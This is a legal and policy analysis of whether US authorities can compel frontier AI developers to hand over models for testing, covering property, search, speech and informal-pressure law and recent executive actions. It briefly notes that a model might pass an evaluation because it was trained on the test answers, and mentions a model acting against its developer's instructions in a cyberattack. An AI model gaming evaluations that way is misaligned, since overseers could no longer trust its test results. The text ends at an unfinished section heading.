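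Suppose a developer spends $2 billion training a model, and CAISI copies the weights, tests them for two weeks and deletes them. The developer can still sell the model, so it would struggle to claim close to $2 billion. If someone stole the government's copy and published it, the loss could be far greater. But the developer would probably have to show that the loss was a direct or predictable result of the government's actions, and the government would argue that the thief was responsible.

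Developers can normally seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, so judges usually won't block a taking that Congress has authorised, as the Supreme Court explained in Monsanto's case. They can still block one that Congress hasn't authorised, as they did for the steel companies. A developer that wants to keep its weights would therefore do better to argue that officials lack the power to demand them than that the compensation is too low.

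### What officials may do with the secrets

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. An employee who breaks it can go to prison for up to a year and must be dismissed. The Act doesn't stop the government from collecting trade secrets or using them internally. Companies can't sue directly under the Act, but *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) allows them to ask a court to stop an agency from disclosing their secrets unlawfully.

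The Act also doesn't cover most government contractors, and agencies often hire outside specialists for red-teaming. A developer would want those specialists to sign their own nondisclosure agreements, and would want to know whether CAISI could share results or model access with foreign testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The threat of prison may deter an official from leaking a model, but it doesn't protect the model if the agency's network is easy to hack.

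### Warrants and inspections

The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. Officials don't need a warrant if the developer agrees to the test, and CAISI normally relies on such agreement.

If investigators have good reason to believe that a developer's computers contain evidence of a crime, a judge can issue a warrant to search them and copy specified data. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026, the data could include the weights of the model involved, if investigators needed to run it to understand what happened. A warrant may be the clearest way to obtain a copy of the weights without the developer's consent. But the need for a suspected crime could be an obstacle, because federal hacking law generally covers intentional access, and it may be hard to show that anyone intended what a model did against its developer's instructions.

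A warrant for a routine inspection is easier to get than a criminal search warrant. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant refused to let a housing inspector into his home without a warrant. The Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed one but didn't require evidence of a violation at that address. The inspection only had to follow reasonable standards, such as checking older buildings in turn. The Court applied similar protection to businesses the same day. A programme that inspected every model above a stated capability could probably meet this standard, if a statute allowed the inspection.

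Inspectors can sometimes enter a business without a warrant if it belongs to a "closely regulated" industry. The leading recent case is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), about a law that made hotels show their guest records to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Supreme Court struck the law down five to four because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment.

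The majority said the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Hotels didn't qualify, even though they needed licences and had to follow many rules, because running one posed no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". AI developers probably wouldn't qualify either. No federal agency licenses them, and the state laws written for frontier models are very new. The government would have a stronger argument about risk than Los Angeles did, since a model that can break into a power grid is more dangerous than a hotel. But it would also need a law that tells companies what inspectors may examine and limits the inspectors' discretion. Section 705 mentions inspections but doesn't create a detailed inspection programme for models.

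BIS should therefore send a subpoena or get a warrant before testing a model on a developer's premises against its wishes. The delay would give the company time to alter or delete the model. The *Patel* majority addressed a similar worry about hotel records by saying that officers could seek a warrant without telling the owner first. Either way, it would still be unclear whether section 705 lets inspectors run a model.

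### Less-used statutes

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an invention kept secret if publishing it in a patent would harm national security. Officials find these inventions by reading patent applications. A developer that treats its weights as a trade secret doesn't have to apply for a patent on them, so the government would have no application to review. A secrecy order might cover a new training method if the developer tried to patent it, but the order wouldn't give the government a model to test.

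The Atomic Energy Act restricts the disclosure of information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons ("restricted data"), even if the person who worked it out never saw a government document. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that an advanced model might deduce such information from public sources. The Energy Department could then declare that models failing certain safety tests are likely to produce restricted data, and require their developers to get permits. The institute thinks this is somewhat unlikely. It would stretch a permit system built for people who handle nuclear secrets, and a permit wouldn't clearly give officials a copy of the weights. Mark and Scher use the Act as a model for new legislation on secret AI research, which is a more promising use of it.

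Section 606(c) of the Communications Act lets the President close or take control of electronic devices that emit radio-frequency signals and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles" during a war or national emergency. Congress was worried that enemy aircraft would navigate by American radio signals. The Institute for Law & AI says the definition could arguably cover most of the computers and data centres used for AI, but it calls such a use completely unprecedented and doubts that courts would allow it. A computer that can run mapping software isn't obviously a navigational aid. Even if a court accepted the argument, control of a data centre wouldn't necessarily include the right to copy a customer's software.

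The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign takeovers of American companies and some smaller foreign investments in companies with critical technology. These can include investments in frontier developers, which need a lot of capital and raise some of it abroad, as OpenAI did from SoftBank. CFIUS can recommend that the President block a deal, or it can approve one if the parties sign a security agreement. The agreement can limit who sees sensitive technology, require the parties to pay for an outside monitor, and let officials inspect the company.

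The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) could ask for audits of who has access to a developer's weights, including those of unreleased models. But its conditions must address a risk created by the foreign investment. It could ask for tests of whether the investor could steal a model, but not of whether an American customer could use the model to make a pathogen. A developer with enough American money could also avoid the conditions by turning the investor away.

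Inspection under a security agreement can be very difficult. In 2022 TikTok, then under Chinese ownership, proposed an agreement that would have let the software company Oracle inspect its source code. Officials rejected it, partly because they doubted anyone could adequately review about two billion lines of code. A frontier model's weights would be even harder to check by reading, so an agreement would have to let the monitor run the model.

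## Does the First Amendment limit compelled testing and disclosure?

The First Amendment probably doesn't stop the government from making a developer test a model, or from collecting the factual results in confidence. It is a much bigger obstacle to making the developer give its opinion of how dangerous the model is, particularly in public. Its effect on an order to delay a release depends partly on whether releasing a model counts as speech, which no court has decided. Unlike a property objection, a valid speech objection can defeat a demand that Congress has clearly authorised, even if the government offers compensation.

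### What the developer has to do

Suppose an agency orders a developer to run 40 practice attacks to test whether a new model can break into hospital networks. Running the attacks is conduct rather than speech, even though engineers type prompts and the model produces text. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), when law schools objected to helping military recruiters. The schools had to send emails and post notices for the recruiters, but the Court treated this as a minor part of a rule that regulated conduct.

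If a model succeeds in 31 of 40 test attacks, an agency may order the developer to report that number. This is compelled speech, but it only requires the developer to state a fact. If the agency also requires the developer to say how worried hospitals should be, the developer has to form and express an opinion, and courts protect companies much more strongly against that kind of requirement.

Who sees the disclosure also matters, because a required notice on the developer's website might make the developer convey the government's message to its customers, which a confidential report doesn't do.

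The agency might also order the developer to keep the model off the market until the test is over. Such an order doesn't compel speech, but if releasing a model is speech, the order is a prior restraint, a ban imposed before the speech takes place. Courts are even more skeptical of prior restraints than of punishments imposed afterwards.

### How closely judges look

Judges normally apply strict scrutiny when a law tells a speaker what to say (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*). The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Judges also use strict scrutiny for laws that single out speech on particular topics. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, used it against a state law protecting employees who skip meetings about their employer's political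 or religious views (Tallman, 2026, *CA Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*).

Commercial speech gets less protection. Advertising is the standard example, though courts disagree about what else counts. Under the *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny named after a 1980 case, the government must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.

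The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to say so. Under this test, a government can compel a commercial disclosure if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Lower courts have applied the test to warnings about cigarettes and sugar, and to labels showing where meat comes from. Some judges would limit it to correcting misleading advertisements, but Sokhansanj and Arnold call this a minority view.

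*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the *Zauderer* test harder to use. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services including abortion. The Supreme Court refused, five to four, to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. The Court also rejected a requirement that unlicensed centres disclose that they had no licence. Although this was a plain fact about the centres themselves, the state hadn't shown a need for the notice, and the rules on its length and translation were too burdensome.

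The majority added that it was not questioning long-accepted safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. But it is unclear how much disagreement makes a fact "controversial". In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule that made shops warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets, although people disagreed about the danger of the radiation. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that courts have since struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about AI, so a compulsory label calling a model dangerous would be vulnerable to a similar challenge.

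### Reports on harm to children

The Ninth Circuit's August 2024 decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta* should worry a testing agency most. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged a 2022 California law covering online services that children were likely to use. Before offering a new service or feature, a company had to write a report on whether the design could harm children, for example by exposing them to harmful content. The company also had to make a timed plan to reduce the risks it found. The state's attorney general could demand the report but had to keep it confidential.

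California compared the reports to ordinary assessments of product risk. The judges held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made companies give opinions on the sensitive question of what content is harmful to children, and then act on those opinions by restricting what children could see. They applied strict scrutiny and found that the state had less intrusive options, such as encouraging voluntary content filters.

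This looks bad for a demand that AI developers assess the risks of their models, but the judges said that a law requiring companies to measure certain other risks and report them to the government might be acceptable. Their main objection was that California's law was about the risk of children seeing speech the state disliked. That objection doesn't apply to a report on whether a model can break into a hospital network. A report on whether a chatbot will explain how to make a pathogen is more open to it, because the danger comes from what the user reads.

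A court ruled against California's reporting requirement even though the reports would be confidential. But in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment manager's objection to giving the SEC a list of its holdings, noting that the SEC was the only audience. The two rulings are compatible because the investment manager had to report facts, while the online companies had to give opinions. An existing red-team log is much more like the list of holdings than the California reports.

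An agency should still be careful with what it collects. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped California from requiring charities to confidentially disclose their major donors to the state. The state had rarely used the lists in investigations and had let some of them leak. That case was about freedom of association, but a developer could cite it against an agency that collects test reports without reading them or keeping them safe.

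### Reports on content moderation

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (September 2024) shows that even a statistic can depend on an opinion, such as what counts as hate speech. The case concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they handled hate speech, racism, extremism and disinformation. The reports had to include any definitions the companies had for these categories and the number of posts they had flagged or removed in each. The attorney general would publish the reports.

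The trial judge had upheld the law under *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not commercial speech and that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny. California called the law a transparency measure, but the judges replied, in effect, that it matters what a company has to disclose. Counting racist posts, for example, requires someone to decide which posts are racist. The judges suggested that a law could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. California later settled and agreed not to enforce the disputed parts.

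An AI evaluation can avoid some of this difficulty by defining success in advance. Evaluators can determine definitively whether a model obtained a particular file from a test network, but they can't do the same for the number of "harmful" answers it gave unless the evaluation specifies how to grade them.

### The label on conflict minerals

A government can also lose a First Amendment case by telling a company how to describe a true fact. In 2010 Congress told companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products, such as tin and gold, had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If a company couldn't rule this out, it had to tell the SEC and state on its website that the products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

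In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to strike down the required description. The majority thought *Zauderer* applied only to advertising and labels at the point of sale. It also held that the government hadn't shown that the description would reduce the violence, and that the wording made companies confess moral responsibility for it. Judge Srinivasan dissented because the phrase had a technical definition and companies could explain it in their own words.

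The manufacturers didn't challenge the rest of the reports under the First Amendment, so companies still had to investigate their suppliers and file what they found. Similarly, an AI agency's requirement to report that "the model completed 31 of 40 attacks" would be much less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a requirement to state that "this model has not been found to be safe", even if the agency defined the second phrase precisely.

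### The two latest disputes in California

The closest AI case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. The summaries must cover where the data came from, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. xAI says the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

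Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare models. He applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, since the case had little to do with misleading advertisements, and found it too early to say whether the law required more than necessary. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, he also warned of "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

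On appeal, California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* supports the state, although the institute usually argues for limits on government power over speech. On 18 November, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had published no ruling ten days later (Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

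On 9 November, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on two California climate reporting laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. SB 253 covers an estimated 1,971 companies and SB 261 an estimated 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

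The Ninth Circuit allowed California to keep requiring companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It treated the reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's operations that matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's comparison of emissions figures to "product warnings in capital markets". The requirement passed intermediate scrutiny, partly because studies had found that such reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

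The state will probably lose on the rest. Companies would also have had to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions. The judges held that this was not commercial speech, because it concerned other people's conduct and had too little to do with the company's own business. They rejected SB 261 because it requires companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their plans. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes the distinction as one between historical facts and value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject.

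The ruling decides only whether California can enforce the laws while the lawsuit continues. One judge partly dissented, and WilmerHale expects further appeals. The trial judge must still decide whether the acceptable part of SB 253 can stand without the part about suppliers and customers. If not, California could lose the whole law. An agency that put a factual question and a speculative one in the same AI rule would run the same risk.

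### A score on a named evaluation

A developer would probably lose a First Amendment challenge to an order to run the 40 hospital attacks and tell the Commerce Department how many succeeded. Most of the order concerns conduct, and the developer would be reporting a fact about its own model to the department alone. The developer would do better to argue that no statute allows the department to order new tests.

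If a state made the developer publish the score, a judge would have to decide whether the score is commercial speech. If the model is on sale, customers choosing between models might well care about its score. If the company uses the model only in-house, the state could use the climate ruling to argue that investors want to know whether the company could face lawsuits over what the model does.

The developer's best objection is probably that a score isn't as neutral as a measurement of gas. Whoever chose the 40 attacks decided which abilities matter, and a model might pass because someone trained it on the answers. The state could reduce this problem by letting the developer publish its own explanation next to the score. It should also avoid calling any score a "fail".

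Under *Central Hudson*, the state would also need evidence that publishing scores helps. California had studies for emissions, but a comparable study of AI scores would be hard to produce because catastrophes are rare and developers change their models for many reasons. The state could argue more modestly that publication informs customers and investors, and it wouldn't need to prove that publication prevents attacks.

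### An essay on catastrophic risk

A government would find it much harder to defend an order that made a company publish an essay on how likely its model is to contribute to a catastrophe in the next two years, and what the company should do about it. Like SB 261, the order would require predictions, as well as judgements about how the company should run its business. The essay would also be rather like a report on customers' emissions, because much of the risk depends on what people outside the company do with the model.

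The government could answer that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, and that cyberattacks aren't a political topic in the way abortion is. It also has a better answer than California did about less intrusive options. The judges in the climate case thought California could estimate the emissions of suppliers and customers itself, but an agency can't easily estimate the abilities of a model it has never used.

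But strict scrutiny also requires narrow tailoring, and the agency could instead ask for the test logs and draw its own conclusions. The climate judges suggested that California could regulate emissions directly rather than compel speech about them. By that reasoning, a judge might more easily uphold a rule that requires a safeguard than one that makes the developer explain in writing why the safeguard is needed. That result is odd if the aim is to burden companies less, but the First Amendment protects speech and doesn't shield companies from regulation in general.

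Making the essay confidential would help somewhat, though confidentiality wasn't enough in *NetChoice*. The safest approach is to demand any risk assessment the developer has already written. The developer then only hands over a record, as it would in an ordinary investigation. But a developer worried about such demands might stop writing candid assessments.

### An order to wait for a government test

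An order to delay a model's release until CAISI has tested it raises the question of prior restraint. In 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled against it even though officials claimed that publication would endanger national security. In 1979, however, a judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on it.

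Mark and Scher distinguish these bans, which they call classic prior restraints, from administrative prior restraints, which require a company to get a permit before releasing something. They think a ban on publishing AI research would be a classic prior restraint and very hard to justify. They expect a permit system for models with proper procedural safeguards to survive a First Amendment challenge, even if releasing a model is speech.

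Those safeguards come mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that such a board must decide quickly and must itself go to court if it wants to ban a film, and that the court must rule promptly. An order to wait "until testing is complete" would fail this standard because CAISI could take as long as it liked. An order that expired after 21 days unless the government persuaded a judge to extend it would be much more likely to pass.

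These protections apply only if the order restricts speech. An order that stops a developer from publishing a research paper clearly does, but it is harder to say whether an order covering code, weights or model output does.

Judges have given the most protection to source code, which programmers read and discuss. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a mathematician wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. That opinion isn't binding, because the full court agreed to rehear the case and the government then loosened its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that source code is protected speech, but it told judges to consider what the code can do.

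Mark and Scher argue that weights don't deserve the same protection because engineers don't discuss a model parameter by parameter, and the numbers instruct a machine instead of expressing an idea to a person. They compare weights to object code and read *Bernstein* as refusing to protect it, but the panel left open whether object code is protected.

The best argument on the other side is that people can publish information that no one can read unaided. Researchers study weights to learn how a model works, much as geneticists study DNA sequences. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit said that a program can qualify as speech even though it also makes a computer do something. Mark and Scher acknowledge another version of this argument, that a language model's function is to express things, so nobody can separate its functional and expressive parts.

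Even if publishing weights is speech, the government could restrict it because of what the weights do. In *Corley*, the judges upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban targeted the unlocking. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law forcing the sale or shutdown of TikTok in the United States. The Court assumed the First Amendment applied, but accepted the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data. An order to hold back a model that can attack computers has a similar justification, unrelated to any idea the model might express.

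Whether the First Amendment protects a model's output is a separate question from whether it protects the weights. One argument for protecting output is that a person can use a model to write a speech, just as they might use a typewriter, and the public has a right to read the result. The developer can also argue that it shapes the model's answers through training, as an editor shapes a newspaper. The main argument against protection is that no person intended the particular words, and even the developer often can't predict them. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect output as the user's speech, but not to give the model speech rights of its own.

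The early evidence from the courts is mixed. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled in a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech.

The reason for the order would also matter. If the government delays a model because the model can break into networks without human help, the order mostly regulates conduct. If the delay is because of what the model tells people about a virus, the developer can argue that the order targets the content of speech and must pass strict scrutiny. The government might still win if the danger is serious enough. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, although it accepted that the ban restricted speech because of its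 content. Courts would almost certainly strike down a delay based on the model's political opinions.

### Points no court has decided

No known ruling addresses whether the government can compel an AI evaluation, or whether an evaluation score is factual and uncontroversial. It is also unclear whether the *NetChoice* judges' tolerance for other kinds of risk report extends to reports on catastrophic risk, and whether a confidential report on a new test is the kind of factual report at issue in *Full Value Advisors*. No appeals court has said whether model weights or output are speech or, if they are, how long a government could delay a model's release for testing.

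The Ninth Circuit's decision in xAI's appeal could settle part of this question for California, where most leading US developers have their headquarters. If the court holds that facts about how a company built a model are commercial speech, test scores would probably qualify too. But AB 2013 requires only public summaries of training data, so the ruling may offer little guidance on confidential test reports and none on requirements to delay a release.

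## When does voluntary testing become compulsory in practice?

Testing becomes compulsory in practice when a developer expects the government to punish a refusal. Voluntary testing in the US moved much closer to this in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market and OpenAI then limited a launch at officials' request. But no developer has publicly refused a pre-release test, so the consequences of refusing are unknown. The government has no clear way to enforce the voluntary arrangements in court, though a company that publicly promises tests and doesn't run them may still face legal action from the FTC or a state.

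### The agreements with CAISI

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed CAISI in 2025. The agreements were to give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They didn't require anyone to publish test results, and they didn't cover other frontier developers (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models, with CAISI leading the evaluations (giga.law, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*).

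"Access" could mean anything from an ordinary account to a copy of the weights, and the public knows little about what CAISI gets. No developer is publicly known to have given CAISI a copy of its model weights. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had let CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute test configurations ranging from fully protected to completely unprotected. That is better access than any US agency could confidently demand by law, but Anthropic gave it voluntarily, and other developers may offer less.

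A memorandum of understanding usually records what two sides intend to do without binding either of them. If OpenAI withheld a model from CAISI, CAISI would probably have no legal right to access it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners"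 who get the model early.

The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with those partners, which may be well before the public gets it. A developer that gives officials access on 1 March could let banks and power companies start using the model on 31 March, then open it to everyone in May. Because the period is "up to" 30 days, it could also be only two days.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework. CAISI could still test such a model under the older agreements. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may not know the threshold until it asks. The Congressional Research Service warns that a review might be too short to find the risks, and that participating companies may face more probing questions about their training data and red-team results.

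Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite the framework as their authority for a licensing system. But the order doesn't limit their other legal powers, including export controls, so the Commerce Department didn't violate it ten days later by telling Anthropic to get an export licence. Anthropic also couldn't have sued to enforce the disclaimer, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

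### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the President to release it, objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). The framework was still secret in mid-October. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), outsiders couldn't tell by then which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would be a serious problem for Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on access to American models.

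According to one report, the framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download. The executive order doesn't support this. Its definition of a covered model depends on the model's hacking ability, not on how the developer releases it, and the disclaimer about licensing mentions "publication" as well as release. The agencies could still have added an exclusion when they wrote the framework, but the report can't be confirmed while the text is secret. Excluding open-weight models would be strange, since developers can't take them back after release.

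### Is this licensing under another name?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but thinks the steps do together. He also sees the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. He says experts across the political spectrum agree that this is de facto licensing.

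Conner is open to some government control of releases. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. His main worry is secrecy, because the administration could, for example, let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while keeping it from the Democrats, without anyone outside knowing.

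One objection to calling voluntary testing compulsory is that a developer can still refuse. Unlike selling a drug without FDA approval, releasing a model without showing it to CAISI is legal. If Ball and Frazier are right to doubt that current law could support a compulsory test, a company that refused would have a good chance of eventually winning in court.

### What happened when the government asked

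The best evidence for Conner's view is the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 26 June. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. At the officials' request, it began with a preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

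OpenAI's reluctance and the timing make it hard to describe its agreement to the limited launch as a normal business decision. When OpenAI agreed, the Commerce Department had been restricting Anthropic's models for two weeks, and Fable was still unavailable. The new framework didn't exist yet, and no published rule or agreement is known to have required what officials were asking for.

However, the government got a 12-day delay from OpenAI. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention any test that GPT-5.6 had to pass, and the public doesn't know what officials did during that time.

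Anthropic's experience is harder to fit into either account. Officials had tested Fable and reportedly approved it before the launch, but the Commerce Department restricted it three days later. A licensed company could have relied on its licence, or at least demanded to know why it was being taken away. Anthropic went through a review without gaining that protection, which makes the arrangement worse than licensing for a developer.

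The Pentagon's supply-chain designation followed a refusal by Anthropic, as did the June order if David Sacks's disputed account is right, but in neither case had Anthropic refused to be tested. Other developers could reasonably conclude from these disputes that saying no to this administration hurts a company's business. The disputes don't show that a company would lose its foreign customers for refusing CAISI testing.

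"Licensing" therefore seems a fair description of how GPT-5.6 reached the public, but it is too early to apply the term to the whole system. Kessler told Congress in July that developers had now seen what BIS could do to companies that didn't take part, which makes Conner's view more plausible, but only an actual refusal would settle the question.

### When a request becomes an unconstitutional threat

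The law on informal pressure comes mostly from cases about speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban anything, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done, and one distributor stopped selling the listed books. Justice Brennan wrote that "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats", and the Supreme Court held that this was censorship even though the commission had only "advised" people.

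*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a regulator with enforcement power, Maria Vullo, who supervised insurance companies in New York. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's First Amendment claim go ahead. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but they can't use their regulatory powers to coerce companies into punishing its speech.

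To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look in particular at the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. For GPT-5.6, a judge would probably find that the government had plenty of power over OpenAI. The public evidence on the other factors is thinner. OpenAI described a request, and nobody has reported that an official threatened the company. A lawyer arguing coercion would point to what had just happened to Anthropic and say that officials didn't need to make a threat explicit.

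The bigger difficulty is that these cases protect speech. Even if a judge accepted that releasing a model is speech, OpenAI would have to show that officials delayed GPT-5.6 to suppress that speech rather than to prevent attacks. The claim would be much stronger if officials delayed a model until it stopped criticising the President. Conner worries about secret demands of that kind, but there's no public evidence of one.

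A developer could argue instead that officials had no legal authority to delay a launch, but courts normally review only final agency decisions that have legal consequences, and a request has none. The government can answer that OpenAI was free to ignore the request. A developer may therefore have to refuse and wait for a formal order before it has anything to challenge.

### Who could sue, and why a developer might not

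Someone other than the company under pressure can sometimes bring the case. In *Bantam Books*, publishers sued over letters sent to their distributor, and in *Vullo*, the National Rifle Association sued over pressure on insurers. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 and couldn't get it might try the same thing.

The customer's main obstacle would be *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which two states and several social media users complained that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court threw the case out because they couldn't show a clear enough link between that pressure and the platforms' actions against them, or that they were likely to be harmed the same way again. The link is easier to show for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI publicly said it limited the launch because of the government's request. But the restriction ended quickly, and a customer asking a judge to stop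 future requests would have to show that another one was coming. Damages are hard to get too. After the *Vullo* case returned to the lower courts, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

A developer could show harm more easily, but it has several reasons not to sue. A lawsuit would probably last longer than the delay. OpenAI waited 12 days for approval, and a judge might have taken that long to schedule the first serious hearing. The government could also respond by replacing its request with a formal export order, which would do far more damage. The developer may want government contracts, or be about to sell shares to investors who dislike uncertainty. A court case could also make public the internal test results that worried officials.

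Some developers may want the tests. Government specialists know things about cyberattacks and nuclear weapons that a company can't easily find out, and a developer can tell its customers that these specialists examined the model. A company's cooperation therefore doesn't prove that it was coerced. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos even while it was suing the Pentagon.

### The White House Accord

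In September the administration tried to get public promises from the whole industry. On the 29th, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four parts. Developers should monitor what their models can do during training and use, including any dangerous cyber, biological or chemical abilities, and should keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them independently. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved.

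The agreement goes further than the executive order in some ways, because it covers biological and chemical risks and models still in training. But it doesn't give the government a right to test anything or to see an auditor's report. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, which implies that they aren't law now. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The government would be unlikely to win a breach-of-contract case, since the duties are vague and the companies apparently got nothing specific in return. Wheeler (2026) complains in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the agreement lets companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

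Companies may have felt some pressure to sign. The vice chairs of the President's AI task force include Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson, whose FTC is investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that both men attended the task force's meeting with the companies on 3 December. But Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, has not signed, and no penalty for staying out is publicly known.

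### How a public promise can become enforceable

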